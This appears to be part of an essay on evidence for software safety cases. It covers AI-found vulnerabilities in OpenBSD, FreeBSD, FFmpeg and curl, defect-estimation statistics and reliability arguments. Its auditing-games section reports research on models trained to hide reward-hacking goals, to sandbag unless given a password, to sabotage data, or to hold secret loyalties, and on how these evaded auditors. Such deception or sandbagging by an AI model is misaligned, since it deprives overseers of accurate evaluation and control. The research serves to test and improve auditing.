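Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the networking code of OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw, which let a remote machine crash the system, combined two mistakes. One was a missing check that was normally harmless. The other was on a path that looked unreachable because it required a single number to be both below one limit and above a higher one. Arithmetic overflow, which also caused the binary search bug, could make both comparisons true. A reader who noticed only one of the mistakes had a good reason to dismiss it.

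The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and produced several dozen findings besides the old flaw. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

OpenBSD (2026) confirmed the flaw with a patch on 25 March. According to Heise's *OpenBSD 7.9*, the fix took three lines and the developers labelled it a reliability fix. Heise questions whether the bug was as dramatic as the headlines suggested. Carlini and colleagues call it the most critical flaw they found in OpenBSD. That a thousand attempts by a strong reviewer found nothing worse than a crash is some evidence in favour of OpenBSD's developers.

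Researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg, a library that decodes video for many major services, so heavily that some have published papers on how to do it. This testing missed a 16-year-old flaw that appears only when a single video frame has more than 65,000 slices, while real video uses a handful. With that many slices, the number of one slice matches a value that the program uses to mean "no slice". The bug dates from 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 made it a vulnerability.

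A fuzzer that alters ordinary videos at random is very unlikely to produce such a frame, but someone reading the code can work out the consequence without seeing one, after noticing that the program stores slice numbers in two different sizes. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the flaw critical and doubt an attacker could do much with it. The search took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. FFmpeg 8.1 fixed three of the vulnerabilities it found.

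*Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes a search of Linux, the largest of these systems, by a different team, Microsoft's FORGE Lab, using an AI system codenamed MDASH. The lab sent 59 reports to the kernel's developers, who had merged 38 fixes by November. Thirty-three of the flaws received entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and the lab showed that eight could give an ordinary user full control of a machine. The merged fixes are good evidence that most of the reports were right, but they don't show how many candidates the lab discarded first or how old the flaws were.

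Memory-safe languages block most memory errors, but not all. Carlini and colleagues report a memory error in a virtual machine monitor written in such a language. It was in one of the few operations where the programmer bypasses the language's protection to reach the hardware. Like most errors in verified systems, it was just outside what was guaranteed.

### Discovery or recall in FreeBSD

The 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw is the most disputed case. A function in FreeBSD's network file system copied data into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it would fit. FreeBSD issued a fix on 26 March 2026 and credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", which confirms that the flaw was real.

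Carlini and colleagues argued that a model cannot remember a flaw that nobody knew about, because the flaw was not in its training data. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026) disputes this for the FreeBSD flaw. The faulty function descends from code that the University of Michigan wrote in 2000. MIT fixed the mistake in its own branch of that code in 2007, but FreeBSD imported an unfixed version the following year. If the model had seen MIT's fix during training, it might have recognised the mistake rather than discovered it.

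Carlini confirmed in an email reply to the blog that he had used Mythos Preview, and explained that he had taken the software that directed his Linux searches and pointed it at FreeBSD instead. The model then found the flaw without further help and ranked it as the most severe. His reply confirms which model found the flaw but doesn't show whether the model had learned from the 2007 fix, which is plausible given the shared ancestry.

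Whether the model recalled the fix makes little difference to how people who relied on FreeBSD should judge the earlier review. If it did, FreeBSD's reviewers had missed a mistake whose correction had been public for almost the entire time. Whether it recalled the fix matters more for predicting how well the model would do on private or unusual software, where no related fix exists for it to remember.

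The blog also reports a test by the security company AISLE in which all eight freely downloadable models tested detected the same flaw. One of them costs 11 cents per million tokens (small units of text). This suggests that the flaw lasted 17 years because nobody had looked closely at that function, and that finding it did not require exceptional skill. However, AISLE tested the models on a flaw that was already public, and recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in an entire operating system. Carlini responds that his team presented the case as a demonstration of exploitation, for which detection is only the first step.

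### Curl and the unchecked reports

A search of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, found much less. In daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, emphasises that the search found only one vulnerability. Heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* (2026) reports that a third party ran Mythos on curl's source code and sent Stenberg five findings. After a few hours of review, his security team confirmed one low-severity vulnerability and one ordinary bug. They rejected the other three findings because curl's documentation already explained the behaviour.

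In a passage quoted by bubbles.town, Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools. But curl's developers had already fixed some 200 to 300 bugs with the help of other AI tools in the previous eight to ten months, after years of fuzzing. Any later search will find fewer bugs, as Csmith eventually did in LLVM. The result could therefore mean that the model was no better than earlier tools, or that it was better but curl had few serious flaws left.

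Real flaws may also matter little in practice. Stenberg describes another AI review of curl in which 41 of 45 findings identified problems, most of them trivial. He observes that AI tools tend to report problems no user has ever run into, whereas users report bugs after something has gone wrong.

The larger totals need even more caution. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the figures for Mythos Preview as of 22 May 2026:

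| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open-source projects searched | 281 |
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 1,900 |
| Candidates that those firms judged real | 1,726 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 |
| Fixes | 97 |

The firms judged 90.8% of the candidates they reviewed to be real. That rate doesn't necessarily apply to the other 21,119, because the reviewed candidates were probably not a random sample. Anthropic said in April that it sent its most severe findings for human review first, and those may also have been the most convincing.

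Contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings more often than independent scorers and maintainers did. Carlini and colleagues report that their contractors agreed exactly with the model on 89% of 198 reports. For the 27 flaws that had CVE entries by 22 May, independent scorers and the software's maintainers disagreed with the model on 14, and the model had rated 13 of those too high. They upheld only one of its eight "critical" ratings. In one case, the maintainers knew that an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential, which the model had not taken into account. The second sample is small, but maintainers know things about how people deploy their software that a contractor reading a report may not.

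The gap between 1,596 reports and 97 fixes exists partly because many reports were recent. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic had also confirmed further flaws that it could not yet send out, because it and its partners had too few people to handle them. During such delays, users are exposed to known flaws. An audit can therefore find defects much faster than they are fixed.

### Which findings become public

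None of these searches shows how often old, well-reviewed programs contain serious flaws. Suppose one team searches ten programs and finds a serious flaw in every one, while another searches 1,000 and finds a serious flaw in ten. If both publish only their successes, readers will see ten reports from each, even though the second team found no serious flaw in 99% of its programs. The curl result is unusual because a maintainer published a search that found almost nothing.

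The count of 281 projects gives a partial denominator. The average is about 82 candidates per project, but many projects could have had none. In April, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that the public had seen only a "highlight reel" of successes, with no rate of false alarms. The later figures partly answer this complaint, but only for the small share of candidates that outsiders had checked.

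Selection also affects which kinds of defects appear. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because a tool can confirm them automatically by detecting illegal memory access. No such tool can confirm that a program gives people the wrong permissions or calculates the wrong dose, since that depends on what the program is meant to do. The specification errors that were hard to find in verified systems are probably just as underrepresented here.

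Schneier and Lie expect these models to do best on popular open-source programs, which resemble their training data, and worse on medical devices or industrial controls. If they are right, finding no defects in a hospital's private software would be weaker evidence of their absence than finding none in curl.

The ages are also selected. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was the oldest among thousands of candidates, so its age is weak evidence of how old the typical flaw is. Its age also doesn't show that the code was reviewed for 27 years, because nobody recorded how often a competent reader examined that part of OpenBSD with the right question in mind. The Shuttle's engineers did record why earlier checks had missed each fault. Without such records, even a reliable model of how defects surface over time could not distinguish years of neglect from years of scrutiny.

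## Experiments that plant defects for reviewers to find

Field records can't show what share of defects a review misses, because nobody knows how many defects in real software remain unfound. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting the defects themselves. If they hide 20 errors in a program and reviewers find 15, the detection rate is 75%.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural ones remain. Suppose the same reviewers, who found 75% of the planted errors, also find 30 that nobody planted. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, those 30 are about 75% of the natural errors, so the program had about 40 and about 10 remain. If natural errors are harder to find, more than 10 remain.

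### Estimating the total from overlap

Engineers can also estimate the total number of defects without planting any. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Engineers have applied this method, called capture-recapture, to software inspections since 1992, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Each reviewer's list of defects counts as one catch.

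Say that two people review a document separately. The first finds n₁ defects, the second finds n₂, and m defects are on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found a share m/n₁ of the first reviewer's defects. If the second reviewer found the same share of all N defects, then m/n₁ = n₂/N, which gives

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If the two lists contain 20 and 15 defects, with 10 in common, N is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the lists contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different defects, so about 5 remain unfound. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses a variant called the Chapman estimate, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1. It gives 29.5 here and still works when the lists have nothing in common, where the simpler formula would divide by zero.

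Now suppose the document also has 20 subtle defects that neither reviewer can see. The reviewers' lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 30, but the true total is 50, and 25 defects remain instead of 5.

Less extreme cases follow the same pattern. Let p₁ and p₂ be the reviewers' average chances of finding a defect, and let c be the covariance of those chances across the defects, which is positive when defects that are hard for one reviewer to find tend to be hard for the other. The formula gives roughly N / (1 + c/(p₁p₂)) instead of the true number, N. In the example, p₁ is 0.4, p₂ is 0.3 and c is 0.08, so the estimate is 30 when the true number is 50.

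The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers look for different things and so find few of the same defects. A Berkeley dissertation on software security, *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, found that manual code review and attacks on the running program complement each other. Using those two methods as the two catches would probably make the estimate too high.

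In practice, capture-recapture usually underestimates the number of defects. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam's *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* attributes this to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet, and corrects for it with a factor based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, which rules out the two-reviewer example above. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes models that allow for differences in defect difficulty and reviewer skill. These models can use data on hard defects that someone occasionally finds, but no model has data on defects that no reviewer could find.

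Nobody can check such an estimate without knowing the true total, so the two methods work best together. *"Not Used Elsewhere"* reports that Eick and colleagues, who brought the method to software, tried it on 13 review sessions where the true number of defects was unknown. Briand and colleagues later used four requirements documents, each seeded with 15 to 29 defects. These were real mistakes that people had made while writing the documents or had discovered later in development. The experimenters put them back and had professionals look for them, 12 in one experiment and 13 in another.

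### What code reviewers miss

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people to review 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. Most were software engineers, and 71% had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers had planted two well-known security flaws. One wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file whenever a database query failed. The other protected stored passwords with MD5, a scheme that attackers have long been able to break.

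| Instructions to the reviewer | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

One sentence of instruction raised the average detection rate for the two flaws from 12% to 54%, and adding checklists brought no significant further improvement. Braz and colleagues say that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. The detection rate rose by a factor of about 4.5.

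Reviewers without the instruction mostly said that they had been concentrating on something else, such as the structure of the code, or that they lacked the knowledge. Some assumed that security was someone else's job. They therefore shared a blind spot, and comparing their lists would have done little to reveal it.

Even among participants looking for security issues, more than half missed the logged password. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws, so the flaws were not especially obscure. The exact rates may not carry over to a paid audit, because the participants were volunteers and 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment left before the end.

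Hiring experienced specialists may not solve the problem either. For the Berkeley dissertation, 30 paid reviewers searched a content management system for security flaws. Their overall effectiveness was low and varied widely, and neither experience nor education predicted who would do well. A safety case that supports a leaf claim with "experienced engineers reviewed the code" leaves out more important information about what the engineers were looking for and what share of known defects they find.

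### Auditing games for AI models

An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, so auditors can't find a bad intention by reading source code. Instead, they question the model, examine its internal calculations or search its training data. To test whether these methods work, researchers play auditing games, in which one team trains a model with a hidden flaw and other people try to find it. They call the flawed model a "model organism", after the mice and flies that biologists study.

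Marks and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective, that is, to aim for whatever scored well in training instead of what its developers wanted, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams of human auditors investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it, and three identified the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

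People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In 2025 Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. If the agents failed independently, four would have been enough to reach that rate, since 1 − 0.87⁴ is 43%. Either the agents shared blind spots or combining their findings sometimes discarded the right answer.

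Anthropic also found that searching the training data and examining the model's internals were key to winning, so an outside auditor who can only chat with a model should not assume the 42% applies to them. The figure may also overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic used the same game to develop the agent. A different agent held many probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the large number of suspicious transcripts it produced.

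*AuditBench* is much larger, with 56 models made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. Some models flatter the user all the time, while others misbehave only in particular settings. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a helper model to write varied passages for the target to continue, and raised this to 58%. Success varied widely by behavior. Using conversation alone, the agent identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users who were wrong in only 17 of 64.

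How the behaviour was planted mattered as much. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. On this group, most tools made the agent do worse. A developer who had tested its auditors only on the easiest group would have been far too confident in them.

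### Games the auditors lost

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test to look less capable. A red team of three or four people trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models.

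In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internals. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and labeling all three honest models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, one fewer than if it had labeled every model honest.

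The red team had trained its sandbaggers to copy the answers of a weaker model, so their mistakes looked like real incompetence. Training a sandbagger on one correct demonstration of the test restored its full performance every time, which makes this a promising way to remove sandbagging. It worked less well for detecting sandbagging, because the same training sometimes improved honest models too.

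Auditors may also fail when the flaw is narrow. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), audits that relied on conversation detected a planted loyalty only when the auditors already knew whom it served.

Anthropic's auditors did better against models that did not try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with the models. Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

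The agent's own reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, including statements of intent, but these were lost in averages and summaries of thousands of conversations. In *AuditBench*, too, summaries of one model's conversations directly described the model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for flattery. Auditors therefore miss some evidence that is already in their notes, and more conversations would not help them notice it.

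### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

Briand and colleagues could reinsert mistakes that people had made. AI researchers usually have to train a flaw into a model, and that flaw can be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

Some planted flaws are too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their models readily confessed until they received extra training not to. They also cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, whereas a natural flaw might be spread more widely. In *Pando* (2026), 720 models make decisions by hidden rules, and when a model explains its rule truthfully, asking it works at least as well as any tool for examining its internals. An auditing game may therefore test little beyond whether the auditor asks, if the model readily discloses its flaw.

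In other respects, planted flaws are too hard to find. Taylor and colleagues note that their red team trained the sandbagging in directly, so the models had no need to reason about it. A model that developed the strategy by itself might reveal it in its written reasoning, but it might also resist auditing better than theirs did. Nobody has settled which is more likely.

Careless training can also spoil the test. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that planting the rule had damaged their general abilities. One answered "yes" or "no" and could no longer give any explanation. When the researchers planted the same rules by a gentler method, one tool, which translates a model's intermediate calculations into words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. The damage had probably contributed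 to the tool's earlier failures. None of the 11 earlier studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed fully reported whether their models could still hold a normal conversation.

Planting a defect sometimes barely changes how a model behaves. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models released with *AuditBench*. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an unaltered model, so an auditor who reports nothing wrong with one of the other six has not necessarily missed anything. The main *AuditBench* results come from larger models, which showed their behaviours more reliably.

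### What detection rate a safety case could cite

Most of these games are too small to give a precise detection rate. The intervals below are standard 95% ranges for the true rate, calculated from the counts alone.

| Game | Detections | 95% interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, hidden objective | 3 of 4 teams | 19% to 99% | Not tested |
| Anthropic, parallel conversations | 7 of 10 behaviours | 35% to 93% | Not given |
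| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 sandbaggers | 1% to 99% | 3 of 3 honest models |
| Treutlein and colleagues, human with agent | 3 of 3 saboteurs | 29% to 100% | 0 of 2 benign models |

Even these wide ranges are optimistic, because they treat the planted flaws as a random sample of the flaws that matter. To support a detection rate of 90% with 95% confidence, auditors would have to find 29 different planted flaws in a row. *AuditBench* has 896 runs for each set of tools, but they cover only 14 behaviours. Repeating a run measures how consistent the agent is on that behaviour, not whether it would detect a different one.

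Experiments should report false alarms alongside detections, because an auditor who accuses every model has a detection rate of 100%. The blue team in the sandbagging game came close to accusing every model. *AuditBench* is similarly lenient, since the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

A safety case could reasonably cite the Treutlein result for a narrow leaf claim, that a similar model is not openly sabotaging its developer's work. The claim would have to specify the auditor, the tools and the time allowed, since the agent alone would have missed two of the three saboteurs. An obvious defeater is that the model might hide its sabotage, or behave well because it recognises the audit as a test. The sandbagging game is the closest evidence on concealed underperformance, but Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

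If a developer doesn't know which kind of planted flaw a real one would resemble, it is prudent to assume the lowest detection rate in the plausible range. For the agent in *AuditBench* that rate is 22%, so a similar audit would miss nearly four in five hidden behaviours. Stronger agents may well do better. Developers could measure the detection rate by including newly made flawed models, and some benign ones, in their real audits without telling the auditors which is which. The rate would then at least reflect the people, tools and deadlines that the safety case relies on.

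## How much probability a clean record can support

Planted defects measure how good a search is. Another kind of evidence is a program's record of running for a certain time, or handling a certain number of cases, without an observed failure. Statisticians can turn this record into a probability only by making assumptions. For the very low risks that some safety cases claim, the assumptions usually matter more than the record.

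### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails at an average rate of λ times per hour, at unpredictable moments. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). If λ were 3/t, that chance would be e⁻³, or about 5%. After t hours without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/t, because a program with a higher rate would run that long without failing less than 5% of the time. For example, after 1,000 hours without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the program fails less than once every 333 hours on average.

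Some systems, such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, act only on demand. If such a system fails with probability q on each demand, it handles n demands without failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of 4,602 demands without failure, which allow 99% confidence that q is below 1 in 1,000. The calculation requires each kind of demand to be as common in testing as in real use, and the tester to recognise every failure.

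These numbers are manageable for a reactor but not for an aircraft. To show with 95% confidence that a flight-control program fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, testers would need 3 × 10⁹ clean hours, or about 342,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the test, but not enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and they doubted that anyone could afford more than ten copies.

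Testers can sometimes shorten a test by skipping the time a system spends waiting for input. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, Butler and Finelli's test shrinks to 16 days. But a flight-control program reads its sensors ten or more times a second, so it has no idle time to skip.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote the guidance for airliner software, which sets no numerical limit on software errors because no available method could show that a program met it. British nuclear guidelines allowed a numerical failure rate for safety-critical software, but nobody could assume a rate lower than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed a lower risk had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

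### Starting from ignorance

The rule of three puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but it doesn't give the probability that the program will run through next year without failing. An engineer needs a prior to calculate that probability. A prior is a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test, and Bayes' theorem combines it with the test result.

Littlewood and Strigini tried to represent an engineer who knows nothing, by giving every value of λ equal weight. After t₀ clean hours, the weight on each value becomes proportional to e^(−λt₀), and averaging over all of them gives

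chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another 10,000 is 9%. Counting trials instead of hours gives nearly the same result. If every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, the chance of passing n more trials after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), slightly over half.

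A flat prior assumes more ignorance than anyone really has. It gives a rate between 100 and 101 failures per hour the same weight as a rate between 0 and 1, although no working program fails 100 times an hour. Littlewood and Strigini concede that the prior is unrealistic. They also tried a more common way of expressing ignorance, but it gives no usable prediction when there have been no failures. They argue that these details hardly matter, because different methods agree to within about a factor of ten unless an engineer starts with very strong beliefs, and the gap between feasible tests and aircraft requirements is many factors of ten.

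Strong prior beliefs can make up for limited test evidence, but then the test adds almost nothing. Littlewood and Strigini imagine an engineer who, after 1,000 hours without a failure, wants to conclude that a program has an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their solutions, the engineer must have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the 1,000 hours raised it by only four percentage points.

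### A chance that nothing is wrong

Proof and careful review can justify a different kind of prior. An engineer may believe that a program has some chance of never failing, rather than that it fails very rarely. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) call software "perfect" if it will never fail in a specific operating environment, which is a weaker requirement than having no defects. Bentley's binary search had a defect, but it was perfect in this sense for a hospital with 100,000 drugs.

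Let p be the probability, before any trials, that the program is perfect. If it isn't, it fails on each trial with some unknown probability q. A perfect program is certain to pass n trials, and an imperfect one passes them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of failure on the next trial is

(1 − p) × q(1 − q)ⁿ / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The bottom of this fraction is at least p. The top cannot be very large either, because q(1 − q)ⁿ is small at both extremes. A program with a high q would almost certainly have failed already, and one with a tiny q is unlikely to fail next time. The worst case lies between them, at q = 1/(n + 1), where q(1 − q)ⁿ is about 1/(e × n), with e ≈ 2.718. The chance of failure on the next trial is therefore at most about

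(1 − p) / (p × e × n)

This holds even if the engineer has no idea which values of q are likely. With p = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the formula gives 0.1 / (0.9 × 2.718 × 1,000) = 0.000041, or about 1 in 24,000. Bishop and colleagues, who kept the full denominator, got 0.000039. An engineer who initially considered every value of q equally likely would expect a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 after the same trials.

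| Chance of perfection before testing | Highest failure probability after 1,000 clean trials | After 100,000 | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 270,000 | At least 50% |
| 90% | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 2.4 million | At least 90% |
| 99% | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 27 million | At least 99% |

The last column shows the largest difference from the flat prior. Under the flat prior, the chance of survival falls towards zero as the future gets longer. A perfect program survives any future, so the chance of survival never falls below p, and clean trials can only raise it.

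By the same cautious reasoning, Bishop and colleagues calculate that to claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 with no operating history, an expert would have to be 99.91% sure that it is below 1 in 10,000. The remaining 0.09% of doubt includes the possibility that the program always fails. A short period of use without failures rules that out. An expert who is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 0.0005 can claim only 0.0105 at first, but 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure.

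Critics who say p should be zero for any large program are right about a web browser or the whole of Linux. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, restrict a nonzero p to extremely simple programs that have been extensively analyzed. Bishop and colleagues add that experts find it easier to judge whether a simple program is completely right than to estimate a tiny failure rate. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later relax the condition from "perfect" to "quasi-perfect".

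A harder objection is that nobody knows how to measure p. Littlewood and Rushby find values between 99% and 99.99% credible for well-verified programs, but they admit that nobody has experience assessing such numbers. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) proposed experiments to test whether confidence in fault-freeness predicts failure-free operation.

The record of earlier projects is one possible source of evidence. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues develop this approach in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, and Littlewood and Strigini give a simple version. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and the engineer began with no knowledge of its success rate, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in a row would justify 90%, and 98 would justify 99%. But the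 earlier programs must resemble the new one, and there is no accepted measure of resemblance. Few verified systems have records good enough to count, so 90% is much easier to defend than 99% on this evidence alone.

A proof also doesn't make a program perfect, since the specification may be wrong. The value of p has to account for every way a program with a correct proof could still fail harmfully.

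### Two programs that fail together

If one program can't be shown to be reliable enough, engineers might use N-version programming, in which they have separate teams write two or three versions and combine their outputs by voting. If each of two versions fails once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail once in a million cases.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program for part of an anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million test cases.

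Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the test cases. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 cases if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Many of the shared failures involved programs from both universities, so having been taught at the same place does not explain them.

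Littlewood and Rushby describe the usual explanation, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each of two programs fails on a tenth of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. Even if their failures on hard inputs are unrelated, both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or 1 in 10,000. That is 100 times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates would suggest. In general, the chance of a joint failure is

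q₁q₂ + covariance

where the covariance measures how far inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the other. The same kind of term makes capture-recapture underestimate the number of defects.

Knight and Leveson's programmers were all students, and the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. Still, the most experienced real-time programmer among them made several of the shared mistakes. Proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli report that other experiments confirmed the result. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers cannot calculate the benefit of extra versions by assuming independence, not that extra versions are useless.

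Engineers also cannot establish independence by testing. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent programs would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If they instead fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure, and a tester who therefore assumes independence will overstate the system's reliability a thousandfold.

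The question is topical again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). Several versions from one model could easily share more mistakes than the students' programs did, because they all come from the same training.

### A second program that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplying probabilities is legitimate. They use the example of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might be perfect.

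The primary system fails on a demand with probability q, and the secondary system is imperfect with probability r. If the secondary system is perfect, the reactor always shuts down when it should. If it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which it fails whenever the primary system does. Protection therefore fails only if the primary system fails and the secondary system is imperfect.

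These two events are independent once q and r are known, because whether the secondary system is perfect does not depend on the current demand. The chance that both systems fail is therefore at most q × r. The same step would not work for two ordinary programs, because a failure of the first suggests that the demand is hard for the second too.

In practice q and r are estimates, and a single misunderstanding, such as a wrong safety requirement, could make both too low. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such common causes. With C = 10⁻⁵, q = 10⁻³ and r = 10⁻², the total is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 2 in 100,000. Improving both systems until q and r are 10⁻⁴ would reduce the product to 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000.

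They also describe a rule for engineers who can state only confidence levels, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An engineer who is 95% sure that q is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% sure that r is below 10⁻⁴, can be only 85% sure of a much stronger claim, that the joint failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

This affected a real decision at Sizewell B. Bishop and colleagues recount that the primary system was originally supposed to fail less than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the secondary system could support a stronger claim. Regulators accepted the less strict target, and later tests supported it with high confidence.

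### When the argument is wrong

All these calculations depend on an argument that could itself contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the two sources of risk. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. A risk report gives only P(X|A).

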